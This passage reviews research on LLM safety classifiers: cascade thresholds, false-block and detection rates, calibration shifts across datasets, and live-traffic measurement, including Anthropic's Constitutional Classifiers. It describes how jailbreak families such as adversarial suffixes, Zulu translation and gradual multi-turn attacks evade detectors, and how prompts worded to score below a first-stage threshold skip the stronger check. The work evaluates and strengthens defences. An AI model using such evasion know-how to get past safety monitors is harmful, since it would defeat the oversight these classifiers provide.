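
### A low threshold alone

The first classifier in a cascade can have a low threshold because it doesn't make the final decision to block. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested low-compute ways for Anthropic to detect attempts to get information about biological weapons. In its cascade, the first stage allows every prompt that scores below a low threshold and passes the rest to a large classifier, which decides whether to block them. Anthropic later used two-stage classifiers on live traffic.

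Since the first stage never blocks, the system can block only prompts that the large classifier would have blocked. At a given setting of the large classifier, adding the first stage can reduce false blocks but not increase them. It also can't raise the detection rate, and it lowers that rate whenever an attack scores below the low threshold.

The researchers calculate the cost as:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

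Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. It excludes harmful prompts because they are assumed to be a negligible part of real traffic. This makes f more useful to an operator than the share passed on in a test set full of attacks.

The experiments compared two main types of first stage, an activation probe and a copy of the main model's last layer retrained as a classifier. The real costs are confidential, so the comparison used illustrative ones, given as percentages of the cost of running the main model: 0.1% for the probe, 4.25% for the retrained layer and 100% for the large classifier. To cut the total to 10% of the large classifier's cost, the probe can pass up to 9.9% of harmless prompts to the large classifier, but the retrained layer can pass only 5.75%. To cut it to 5%, the limits are 4.9% and 0.75%.

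Both first stages cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally gave slightly better results, but the probe was the best choice when total compute had to stay below 5%. Given the limits above, the retrained layer could then send almost nothing to the large classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues measured performance with a version of the AUC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They considered the ordinary AUC unreliable at low false positive rates, and the detection rate at a single false positive rate too noisy. By their measure, some of the cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so a low enough threshold removes many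 more of the large classifier's false positives than of its correct detections.

A determined attacker might undo that improvement. Some of the harmful test prompts came from people trying to break an earlier Anthropic system, who had no access to the new classifiers. An attacker who finds a wording that the probe scores below the low threshold avoids the large classifier entirely. A low threshold that lets through only 2% of past attacks therefore gives no guarantee about attacks written to score below it. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

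Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the first stage could also block prompts it classifies as definitely harmful, and escalate only the uncertain ones. In ordinary traffic this would avoid very few second checks, because clear attacks are rare. The stronger argument for a high threshold is that it catches attacks the second check would miss, such as the known jailbreaks that Gemini Flash missed more often than the probe did. However, a benign prompt that scores above the high threshold would be blocked without a second check.

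### When the second check makes more errors

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a cascade in which both stages use the same small security model. A small classifier attached to the model, called a head, gives a quick score. If the head is unsure, the model generates a written answer, and that answer decides. One test used WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign requests:

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate |
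|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Written answer alone | 96.6% | 14.3% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |

The cascade was worse than the written answer alone on both measures, so its only advantage over that method is speed. Compared with the head alone, the cascade caught 5.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests but flagged more than twice as many benign ones. Lowering the head's threshold would also have raised both rates, so a fair test would compare the cascade with the head at a threshold where the head also flags 14.8% of benign requests.

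The cascade's higher false positive rate also implies a minimum share of benign requests that it escalated. If the head's usual threshold lies inside the escalation band, the head blocked at most 6.7% of benign requests outright. At least the remaining 8.1 percentage points of the cascade's rate must then come from benign requests that the head escalated and the written answer wrongly flagged. The escalated share was higher still if the written answer cleared other benign requests.

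The same model did worse at recognising whether a language model's reply is a refusal. The head alone was right 96.5% of the time and the written answer about 77%. Together they were right 82.3% of the time, so the second check undid many of the head's correct decisions. The cascade did help find vulnerabilities in Java code. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of vulnerable and safe code that it judged correctly, was 90.2%, compared with 84.1% for the head and 88.8% for the written answer. Escalation is therefore worthwhile only if the second check does better than the first on the prompts the first is unsure about.

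### Moving the thresholds of a sparse-autoencoder gate

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, tried several threshold pairs on the same system. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained a classifier on features from Llama-3-8B to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. The system refuses immediately with a fixed message if the probability is 0.65 or above, and the model answers normally if it is below 0.30.

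For prompts that score between the two thresholds, the second check uses the same classifier to score each token of the answer as the model writes it. When two tokens in a row score above 0.9, the system starts adjusting the model's activations to push it towards refusing. It stops adjusting them when three in a row score below 0.7.

This monitoring reduced both kinds of error on JailbreakBench, a public test set. With it, the system refused 84.6% of harmful requests and 5.7% of benign ones. A simpler version, in which any adjustment continued for the whole answer, refused 78.3% and 8.4%.

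The researchers compared four threshold pairs using a rough safety score on validation prompts, where higher is safer, and accuracy on two sets of harmless questions:

| Low threshold | High threshold | Safety score | Trivia questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 88% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 83% | 70% | 74% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 61% | 74% | 78% |

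Only the first two rows show the effect of moving a single threshold. Lowering the high threshold from 0.65 to 0.50 raised the safety score by 5 points but cut accuracy by 9 points on trivia and 11 on mathematics. Only questions scoring between 0.50 and 0.65 are treated differently, so at least 9% of the trivia questions must score in that range. Nobody could have predicted from the classifier's AUC of 0.991 on validation prompts that so many harmless questions would score so high.

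The other rows change both thresholds at once, so they don't show which change mattered. The table also omits pairs such as 0.30 and 0.80, which would monitor more answers and refuse fewer prompts outright. The chosen pair is a reasonable compromise among the four, but the comparison doesn't show that it is the best available.

The complete system refused between 5.7% and 6.3% of benign prompts in three test sets. These figures combine immediate refusals, refusals caused by adjusting the activations, and refusals the model would have given anyway. The unmodified model refused 10.8%, 9.8% and 3.1% of benign prompts in the same sets, so the false-block rate of the 0.65 threshold alone could be quite different from the overall rates.

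### The cost of escalating benign prompts

A high threshold can have a false-block rate of zero while many benign prompts still go to the second check. Suppose the high threshold blocks none of 10,000 benign calibration prompts, but 600 of them (6%) fall in the escalation band, as do 380 of 1,000 harmful prompts (38%). If a service receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is harmful, the second check receives about 60,000 benign prompts and 380 harmful ones each day, so about one in 160 of the prompts it checks is harmful.

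Escalating a prompt uses extra compute and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, makes the user wait longer if the system checks the prompt before answering. The delay probably falls mostly on people whose ordinary work involves prompts that resemble attacks, such as security researchers, because these hard negatives are the benign prompts most likely to score between the two thresholds.

As in Lan and colleagues' experiment, the escalated share depends on the mix of prompts, so an operator has to measure it separately for benign and harmful ones:

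escalated share = (1 − base rate) × share of benign prompts escalated + base rate × share of harmful prompts escalated

In the example, the total is 6.0% of real traffic, but it would be 22% on a test set that is half harmful. An operator who used the test figure to plan capacity would buy more than three times as much as necessary.

The second check's false-block rate also has to be measured on the escalated prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 0.3% of short ordinary prompts but 14.1% of short hard negatives. If the 60,000 escalated benign prompts were like the ordinary prompts, Flash would block about 180 of them a day. If they were like the hard negatives, it would block about 8,460, and the whole system's false-block rate would be 0.8% even though the high threshold alone blocks no benign prompts.

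## Experiments that move a classifier or its threshold to other prompts

A classifier's results can change on a new set of prompts for three reasons. It may rank the new prompts less well, so that more benign prompts score above harmful ones. It may still rank them well but give them higher or lower scores, so that a fixed threshold blocks a different share. This probably happened with the Gemini probe that blocked most very long ordinary prompts. Or the new prompts may be easier or harder for any classifier.

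Moving the threshold can correct for scores that are generally higher or lower on the new prompts, but not for a classifier that ranks those prompts less accurately. If the new prompts are just easier to classify, a better result on them isn't new evidence about the classifier.

Several of these changes often happen together. If each of the ten benign prompts in the fifteen-prompt example scored 0.10 higher and the scores of the five harmful ones stayed the same, the AUC would fall from 0.94 to 0.90. The false-block rate at a threshold of 0.75 would rise from zero to 10%.

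### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to separate attacks from benign prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The benign text includes general questions and emails from Enron.

Fomin tested the probes in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so prompts from each dataset appear in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset but one and tests on the one left out. Fomin merged two similar datasets, then left out each of the remaining 17 in turn.

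| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leaving one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100). A likely reason is that a probe can learn which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe can classify an Enron email as benign by recognising its format. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

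This proves that the information is available, but the probes may not rely on it. When Fomin removed the 14 features whose usefulness depended most on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some information about harmfulness too, and Fomin does not claim that dataset shortcuts cause the gap.

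The drop in AUC may come partly from shifts in scores between probes. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the pooled AUC compares scores from all 17 probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when both rank their own prompts well. An AUC calculated within one dataset avoids this problem, but only six datasets contain both attacks and benign prompts. For Llama, those AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking was poor on some unfamiliar datasets and almost perfect on others.

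The false-block rate varied just as widely. These are the rates for the Llama probe at a threshold of 0.5, each measured on a dataset left out of training:

| Benign dataset | False-block rate |
|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions and questions) | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompt-engineering examples) | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6% |
| Enron (emails) | 17.4% |

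When the training data included other Enron emails, the probe flagged only 0.8% of the Enron test emails. A company that trained on its own users' emails and tested on more of them could therefore get a very low false-block rate that would not hold for another kind of email.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overstate how well a classifier works on new prompts, because the left-out dataset may resemble one that stays in training. About 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, are exact copies of prompts in another dataset, and leaving out one dataset does not remove copies of its prompts from the others. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests. The probe detected 71% of these requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 45% when he left out both.

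### A threshold set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) kept each classifier fixed and changed only the benign prompts used to set its threshold. It tested four methods that detect jailbreaks from a language model's internal signals, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. The others are a linear probe; HiddenDetect, which also uses activations; and GradSafe, which uses gradients (the changes to the model's parameters that a prompt would cause in training).

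The researchers set each threshold to block 5% of 200 curated prompts from Dolly. They then applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written. The table shows the share blocked.

| Method | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
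| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would give a rate above about 9% only 5% of the time, but twelve of the sixteen rates exceed that level. The number of calibration prompts doesn't explain the difference either, since an equally small calibration set from ToxicChat gave MTK a lower false-block rate than Dolly did. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, than from Dolly to either.

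Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them is too low. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because the benign examples used to build them included other Dolly prompts. The researchers removed exact overlaps, but new prompts from a source used to build the classifier can still score unusually low, as the Enron emails did.

With MTK's original thresholds, average detection across twelve families of jailbreak was 96.5% with Llama-2, but only because the system blocked almost a quarter of real users' benign prompts. Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-block rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, and average detection with Llama-2 fell to 57.0%.

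The average also hides some near-total failures. One family, SAA, puts a harmful request into a template and adds a suffix designed to defeat the model's safeguards. With Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on SAA but caught only 11.4% of these prompts at a false-block rate of 5.4%. At a false-block rate of 7.6% it caught all of them. Those two rates differ by only 11 of the 500 benign prompts, so with a slightly different benign sample, MTK could have caught every SAA prompt at the lower rate. The failure was more stable with Llama-3, where MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts despite an AUC of 0.918.

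The SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so 500 of them are much weaker evidence than 500 different attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 more, each with a different request. With Llama-2, MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts, but 93.5% after the researchers removed the suffix, so the suffix prevents this classifier from detecting many kinds of request.

Giving MTK examples of SAA can close the gap in its detection of that attack, but it lowers detection of other attacks. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and reset the threshold each time. With Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection of SAA instead fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

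### From 120 false alarms in 120 to none in 1,000

A new threshold can bring the false-block rate to zero without making the classifier useful. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) scores whole conversations, because a user can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. The paper's simplest score is a weighted average of three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information it has accumulated and how much less often the model is refusing.

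They first set a threshold on CoSafe, a dataset of 750 gradual attacks and 1,050 direct ones, with the direct attacks as the negative class. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.9999. But every gradual attack has three user turns and every direct attack has one, so counting user turns alone gives an AUC of 1.

The threshold that caught at least 90% of the gradual attacks was 0.018. The researchers applied it to 120 benign conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, and it flagged all 120. If these conversations are a random sample, the 95% lower confidence limit on the false-block rate is 97.5%.

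They then recalibrated the threshold on their own benchmark, CRA-Bench, whose two versions gave thresholds of 0.994 and 0.643. Neither threshold flagged any of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, so the 95% upper limit on the flag rate for such conversations is 0.3% for each.

At that zero false-block rate, the classifier detects few or none of the original attacks. The highest-scoring gradual attack in CoSafe scored 0.688, so the classifier would catch none of the 750 attacks at a threshold of 0.994. At a threshold of 0.643, it could catch at most about a quarter, because the average score is 0.152.

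On CRA-Bench itself, a threshold of 0.994, meant to catch 90% of attacks, also flagged 67% of the benign conversations, which the researchers had written to match the attacks in length and topic. The same threshold therefore has a false-block rate of zero or 67%, depending on which benign conversations are in the test.

No other threshold would have worked well on CoSafe either. The AUC was 0.083 for its gradual attacks against benign ShareGPT conversations of the same length, so the benign conversation scored higher in about 92% of pairs. Catching 90% of the attacks would have meant flagging 98% of the benign conversations. The underlying cause of the 120 false alarms was this poor ranking, which a different threshold could not fix. Mishra and colleagues explain that the score responds to changes of topic, which are common in ordinary chats.

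Their trained classifier, CRA-Net, usually ranked attacks above benign conversations on new data, but its original threshold missed most of the attacks. The researchers trained it on synthetic conversations and set the threshold to catch 90% of synthetic attacks. They then tested it on the CoSafe attacks, which people had written, and benign ShareGPT conversations of equal length. Its AUC was 0.919, but the threshold caught only 20.7% of the attacks while flagging 1.8% of the benign conversations. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of the attacks would have raised the false-block rate to 16.2%.

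Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on benign conversations instead. They did this for a version of CRA-Net trained to ignore the type of attack, and report no false alarms among 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and 100% detection on CRA-Bench. But they had chosen the threshold, 0.492, on the same 1,000 conversations, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. A threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000, so their scores all lie within a range of 0.016, and a shift of that size could cause every conversation to be flagged.

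The paper also gives a detection rate of 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising the threshold can't increase detection on a given set of scores, so the two rates can't both have been measured on the same set. The 90% may be the calibration target.

### Image-and-text classifiers

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found similar failures in seven models that accept both images and text. They instructed each model to label an input safe or unsafe and used the probability of the "unsafe" label as the score. They set thresholds to flag at most 5% of the safe training images in the UnsafeBench benchmark, then applied them to its test images and to another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench.

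The researchers wrote 15 versions of the instruction. The table gives averages over the seven models for three ways of using them.

| Score | UnsafeBench: safe inputs flagged | UnsafeBench: unsafe inputs caught | HoliSafe-Bench: safe inputs flagged | HoliSafe-Bench: unsafe inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 15 versions | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| Version with the most accurate probabilities in training | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
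| Version with the best detection at the 5% limit in training | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

The thresholds gave a false-block rate slightly above the limit on new images from the same benchmark, but more than three times the limit on HoliSafe-Bench. They also caught a larger share of harmful inputs on HoliSafe-Bench, which suggests that scores there were higher for benign and harmful inputs alike.

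Weng and colleagues also used labelled UnsafeBench images to calibrate the scores as probabilities. On HoliSafe-Bench, the averaged score then flagged 17.4% of safe inputs, the same as without calibration. This is expected when calibration keeps the scores in the same order and the threshold moves with them. The calibrated score from a single version of the instruction flagged 19.5%, but the researchers had also chosen that version differently.

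The task also differed between the benchmarks. The model classifies an image alone in UnsafeBench but an image together with a written question in HoliSafe-Bench, so the researchers adapted the instructions. When they scored the same input with all 15 slightly different wordings of the instructions, the standard deviation of the scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An operator who rewords a classifier's instructions therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

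### Easier and harder test sets

If many different classifiers do worse on the same test set, the cause is more likely to be the prompts or their labels than a fault in any one classifier. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, make this comparison for HERALD, a classifier that tracks how a prompt's activations change across a language model's layers. They trained it on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested it on eight benchmarks with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

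With activations from OLMo2-7B, HERALD's macro-F1 was 99.5% on SimpleSafetyTests and 98.4% on WildJailbreak, but only 74.6% on ToxicChat and 73.1% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The other classifiers showed the same pattern. Across all 16 combinations of method and model, macro-F1 ranged from 89.7% to 99.5% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 52.8% to 78.9% on ToxicChat.

Some of the difference may come from the share of harmful prompts in each benchmark. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of benign ones has a macro-F1 of 92% when half the prompts are harmful, but 80% when only 5% are harmful. Comparing false-block and detection rates would avoid this problem.

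Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) report the counts needed for such a comparison in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They used Jev, the commercial model that Lan and colleagues tested on prompt injection, to screen requests to a small language model. They tested it on 720 harmful prompts, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest, and on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are hard negatives because they resemble the harmful ones.

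| Blocking threshold | AdvBench prompts blocked | XSTest unsafe prompts blocked | XSTest safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 90.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 98.1% | 75.5% | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 let through another 15% of the unsafe prompts on XSTest, but hardly any more on AdvBench. AdvBench prompts are more blatant, with an average score of 0.98 compared with 0.87 for XSTest's unsafe prompts, so far fewer of them fall between the two thresholds. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would therefore underestimate how many unsafe prompts the higher threshold misses on XSTest.

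The higher threshold blocked only one of the 250 safe prompts, but the 95% upper limit on the false-block rate is 1.9%. XSTest's safe prompts are unusually hard. The question "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" scored 0.88, while the average safe prompt scored 0.14. Jev would probably block a smaller share of ordinary prompts at either threshold, but this experiment did not include any.

### How an evaluator's choices affect the results

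The overall false-block rate depends on how many benign prompts come from each source. In Fomin's experiment, the Llama probe blocked 6.8% of all benign prompts, but without the Enron emails the rate would be 3.4%. Fomin also prompted Llama to act as a "security analyst" and classify the text. This method caught 93% of indirect prompt injections, but it flagged 18.9% of all benign prompts and 91.1% of one set of benign emails.

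Removing suspicious-looking prompts from the benign set can lower the measured false-block rate. Mishra and colleagues excluded ShareGPT conversations that contained unsafe keywords. This was a reasonable way to remove harmful conversations without reading them all, but it probably also removed benign ones about crime, medicine or security. Their result of zero false alarms in 1,000 is therefore weak evidence of how rarely the classifier would block users who discuss such subjects.

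**Attacks.** At a fixed threshold, the choice of attacks affects the detection rate and the AUC but not the false-block rate. If the developer instead sets the threshold to reach a target detection rate, subtle attacks require a lower threshold, which can raise the false-block rate. Results can differ widely even between attacks of the same general type. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but Fomin's Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench.

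The choice of attacks can also decide which classifier looks better. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, Fomin's probe caught 45.8% of direct harmful requests and Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7%. At the same rate, the probe caught 11.5% of password-extraction attempts and Prompt Guard 2 caught 100%. An average over both kinds of attack would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluator included.

**Language.** One jailbreak family that Tehabsim and colleagues tested translates harmful requests into Zulu. With thresholds set for a 5% false-block rate on real users' prompts, MTK caught 75.2% of these requests with Llama-3 but only 3.4% with Llama-2, although its AUC there was 0.902. Excluding SAA, nine of the sixteen combinations of method and model had at least one family with an AUC of at least 0.85 but less than 20% detection, and Zulu was such a family in eight of those nine.

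These results concern only attacks. An evaluator needs benign prompts in Zulu to measure how often a classifier blocks them. If the calibration set has no Zulu prompts, the false-block rate for Zulu speakers could be far above the target without changing the measured rate.

**Labels.** A few harmful prompts mislabelled as benign can greatly inflate a low false-block rate. Suppose a share e of the "benign" prompts are really harmful, and the classifier blocks them as often as it blocks other harmful prompts. With a true false-block rate of f and a detection rate of d, the measured rate is:

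measured false-block rate = (1 − e)f + ed

If a classifier blocks 0.1% of benign prompts and 90% of harmful ones, and 1% of the prompts labelled benign are actually harmful, the measured false-block rate is 1.0%, ten times the true rate. A true AUC of 0.990 would fall only to 0.99 × 0.990 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.985, because a mislabelled prompt is as likely to score above a correctly labelled harmful prompt as below it.

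These errors also limit how low the operator can set the threshold. If 1% of the calibration prompts are mislabelled attacks and the target false-block rate is 0.5%, at most half of the mislabelled attacks can score above the threshold. The classifier can therefore catch at most about 50% of similar attacks, however good it is. An operator with a strict target should have someone read the highest-scoring "benign" prompts before setting the threshold.

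Outcome labels can also be wrong. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a reply as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase and Jev hadn't blocked it. One of them checked 40 replies that the unfiltered language model had given to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had called harmful, and only three met their stricter standard of giving usable help. The team therefore treats its detection rates as shares of attack prompts caught, not of harmful replies prevented.

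The published version of MTK has a fixed random seed for each model, which determines the reference prompts, the sample of attacks and part of the classifier. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these seeds with others, about 50 in total. The published seed had the highest average AUC for three models and the second highest for the fourth, so a typical seed would have given worse results. Tehabsim's team draws no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds.

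### Re-picking the threshold for each source

To find out why results change between sources, an evaluator can compare three results for each one:

1. Apply the shared threshold and record the false-block and detection rates.
2. Calculate the AUC within the source, if it contains both harmful and benign prompts.
3. Re-pick the threshold to give the target false-block rate on that source, and record the new threshold and its detection rate.

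If re-picking restores detection at the target rate, the scores had moved but the ranking was still good. If it doesn't, either the classifier ranks this source badly or the source is hard for any classifier. Training on other prompts from the same source helps to distinguish the two. Fomin's results for the Llama probe at a threshold of 0.5 include this comparison for six datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
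|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attacks only) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (benign only) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Deepset seems hard in itself, because training on it hardly helps, though its test set has only 116 prompts. A probe trained on similar prompts does well on Jayavibhav, so the 69.1% reflects a failure to generalise. For Mosscap and Enron, the higher figure may come partly from the probe recognising the dataset, since every prompt in each has the same label.

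Fomin also re-picked the threshold for individual datasets and found that the best value ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. This range doesn't show how much the choice matters, which varied by dataset. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 lowered F1 by 8 points on Deepset, where the best value was 0.01, but by less than one point on Jayavibhav, where it was 0.73. Moving the threshold would therefore not repair the classifier's poor ranking of Jayavibhav's prompts.

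The largest loss, 17 points, was on BIPIA, where the best threshold was also 0.01. But 95% of the BIPIA prompts are attacks, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of about 98%. The threshold with the best F1 may therefore block most of the benign prompts. Choosing a new threshold for a fixed false-block rate avoids this problem if each source has enough benign prompts.

Re-picking the threshold uses the test labels, so it can explain a failure but doesn't show how the classifier would do in deployment. An operator can set separate thresholds for sources that the system can tell apart, such as an email tool and a coding assistant. Otherwise one threshold has to serve them all. If three sources need thresholds of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 to keep false blocks at 1%, a shared threshold must be at least 0.90 to keep to that limit for all three. Attacks from the first two sources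 that score just below 0.90 will then get through, although those sources' own thresholds would have blocked them.

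## Measurements on live traffic

The false-block rate on a test set depends on which benign prompts the evaluator collected. In live traffic, long prompts, prompts in unusual languages and hard negatives count in proportion to how often people send them, so the company doesn't have to guess their shares.

Live traffic lacks labels, however, so the company's logs give a flag rate but not a false-block rate.

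### From a flag rate to a false-block rate

With π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-block rate:

flag rate = πd + (1 − π)f

The company knows only the flag rate, but this limits how high the false-block rate can be, because mistaken blocks can't outnumber all blocks. If nearly all traffic is benign, the false-block rate is at most about equal to the flag rate.

The false-block rate could be almost any value below that ceiling. The table uses an assumed flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 prompts per million, and an assumed detection rate of 90%.

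| Harmful prompts per million | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.050% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% |
| 300 | 270 | 230 | 0.023% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% |

None of the blocks in the first row are correct, compared with nine in ten in the last row. The flag rate can also rise without any change in the classifier, for example when a group of attackers starts using the service.

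To find the false-block rate, reviewers have to read a random sample of the flagged prompts. If they read 200 and judge 180 benign, then about 90% of the blocks are mistakes, and false blocks make up 0.045% of traffic, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.042% to 0.047%. A few days of reading can be enough to measure the rate, provided the company keeps the prompts and the reviewers can agree on what counts as benign.

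Missed attacks are much harder to find this way because they are scattered among the unflagged prompts. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged prompts and found nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on missed attacks would be 0.1% of traffic. That is twice the flag rate in the example, so it barely constrains the detection rate. Developers have to estimate that rate from collected attacks instead.

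### Shadow deployment

A company can measure a classifier's flag rate before the classifier blocks anyone by running it in a shadow deployment. The classifier scores live traffic and the system records what it would have blocked, but users still get their usual replies. If the system also stores the scores, the company can later calculate what the flag rate would have been at any other threshold.

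The flag rate may change once the classifier starts blocking prompts. Some blocked users will reword their prompts and try again. If half of them tried once more and were flagged again, flagged prompts would rise by 50%. Other users would give up or avoid the topic, which would lower the flag rate. Attackers learn nothing from a classifier that never blocks, so a shadow deployment can't show how they would adapt to it.

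### The 0.38% figure for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic has published measurements for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model writes examples for each topic, and Anthropic fine-tunes the classifiers on them.

In the first generation, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe, one classifier screens the prompt and another scores the reply as the model writes it. Each has its own blocking threshold. The researchers tried combinations of the two and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

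- On WildChat conversations of several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate for the model without classifiers.
- On single-turn WildChat prompts, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring needless refusals, they could add at most 5 percentage points.

The next test used a version trained to block information about chemical weapons. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with the same model without classifiers, a net increase of 19 refused conversations. If each was a separate case, the 95% interval for the increase is about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

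The 0.38% measures added refusals. It differs from the flag rate because it excludes flagged conversations that the model would have refused anyway. It also isn't exactly a false-block rate. Sharma and colleagues describe the increase as false positives, but they don't report that anyone checked whether the 19 conversations were benign. Most of them probably were, since very few people ask a chat service about chemical weapons, so 0.38% is a reasonable estimate of the extra share of benign conversations that the classifiers blocked.

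The refusal rate depended heavily on what the constitution covered. The same improved method, applied to an earlier constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An early prototype had refused about 44%, because the researchers had designed it and set its thresholds to stop as many attacks as possible. Even without labels, it is clear that nearly all of the prototype's refusals were mistakes.

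### Chemistry questions

An average false-block rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for people who work on a sensitive subject, so Sharma and colleagues also ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on three sets of chemistry questions.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (added refusals) |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% (added refusals) |
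| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Exam questions are written to be benign, so the last two figures are real false-block rates, unlike the figure for Claude.ai. The classifiers blocked about one in four of the hardest questions. If one Claude.ai conversation in a hundred resembled a GPQA chemistry question, those conversations would make up more than two-thirds of the 0.38%.

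The WildChat set contains 1,000 real conversations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified as chemistry-related with at least 99% confidence. The guarded model refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. This increase in refusals was nine times the increase on ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The researchers call these conversations benign but describe selecting them by topic, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

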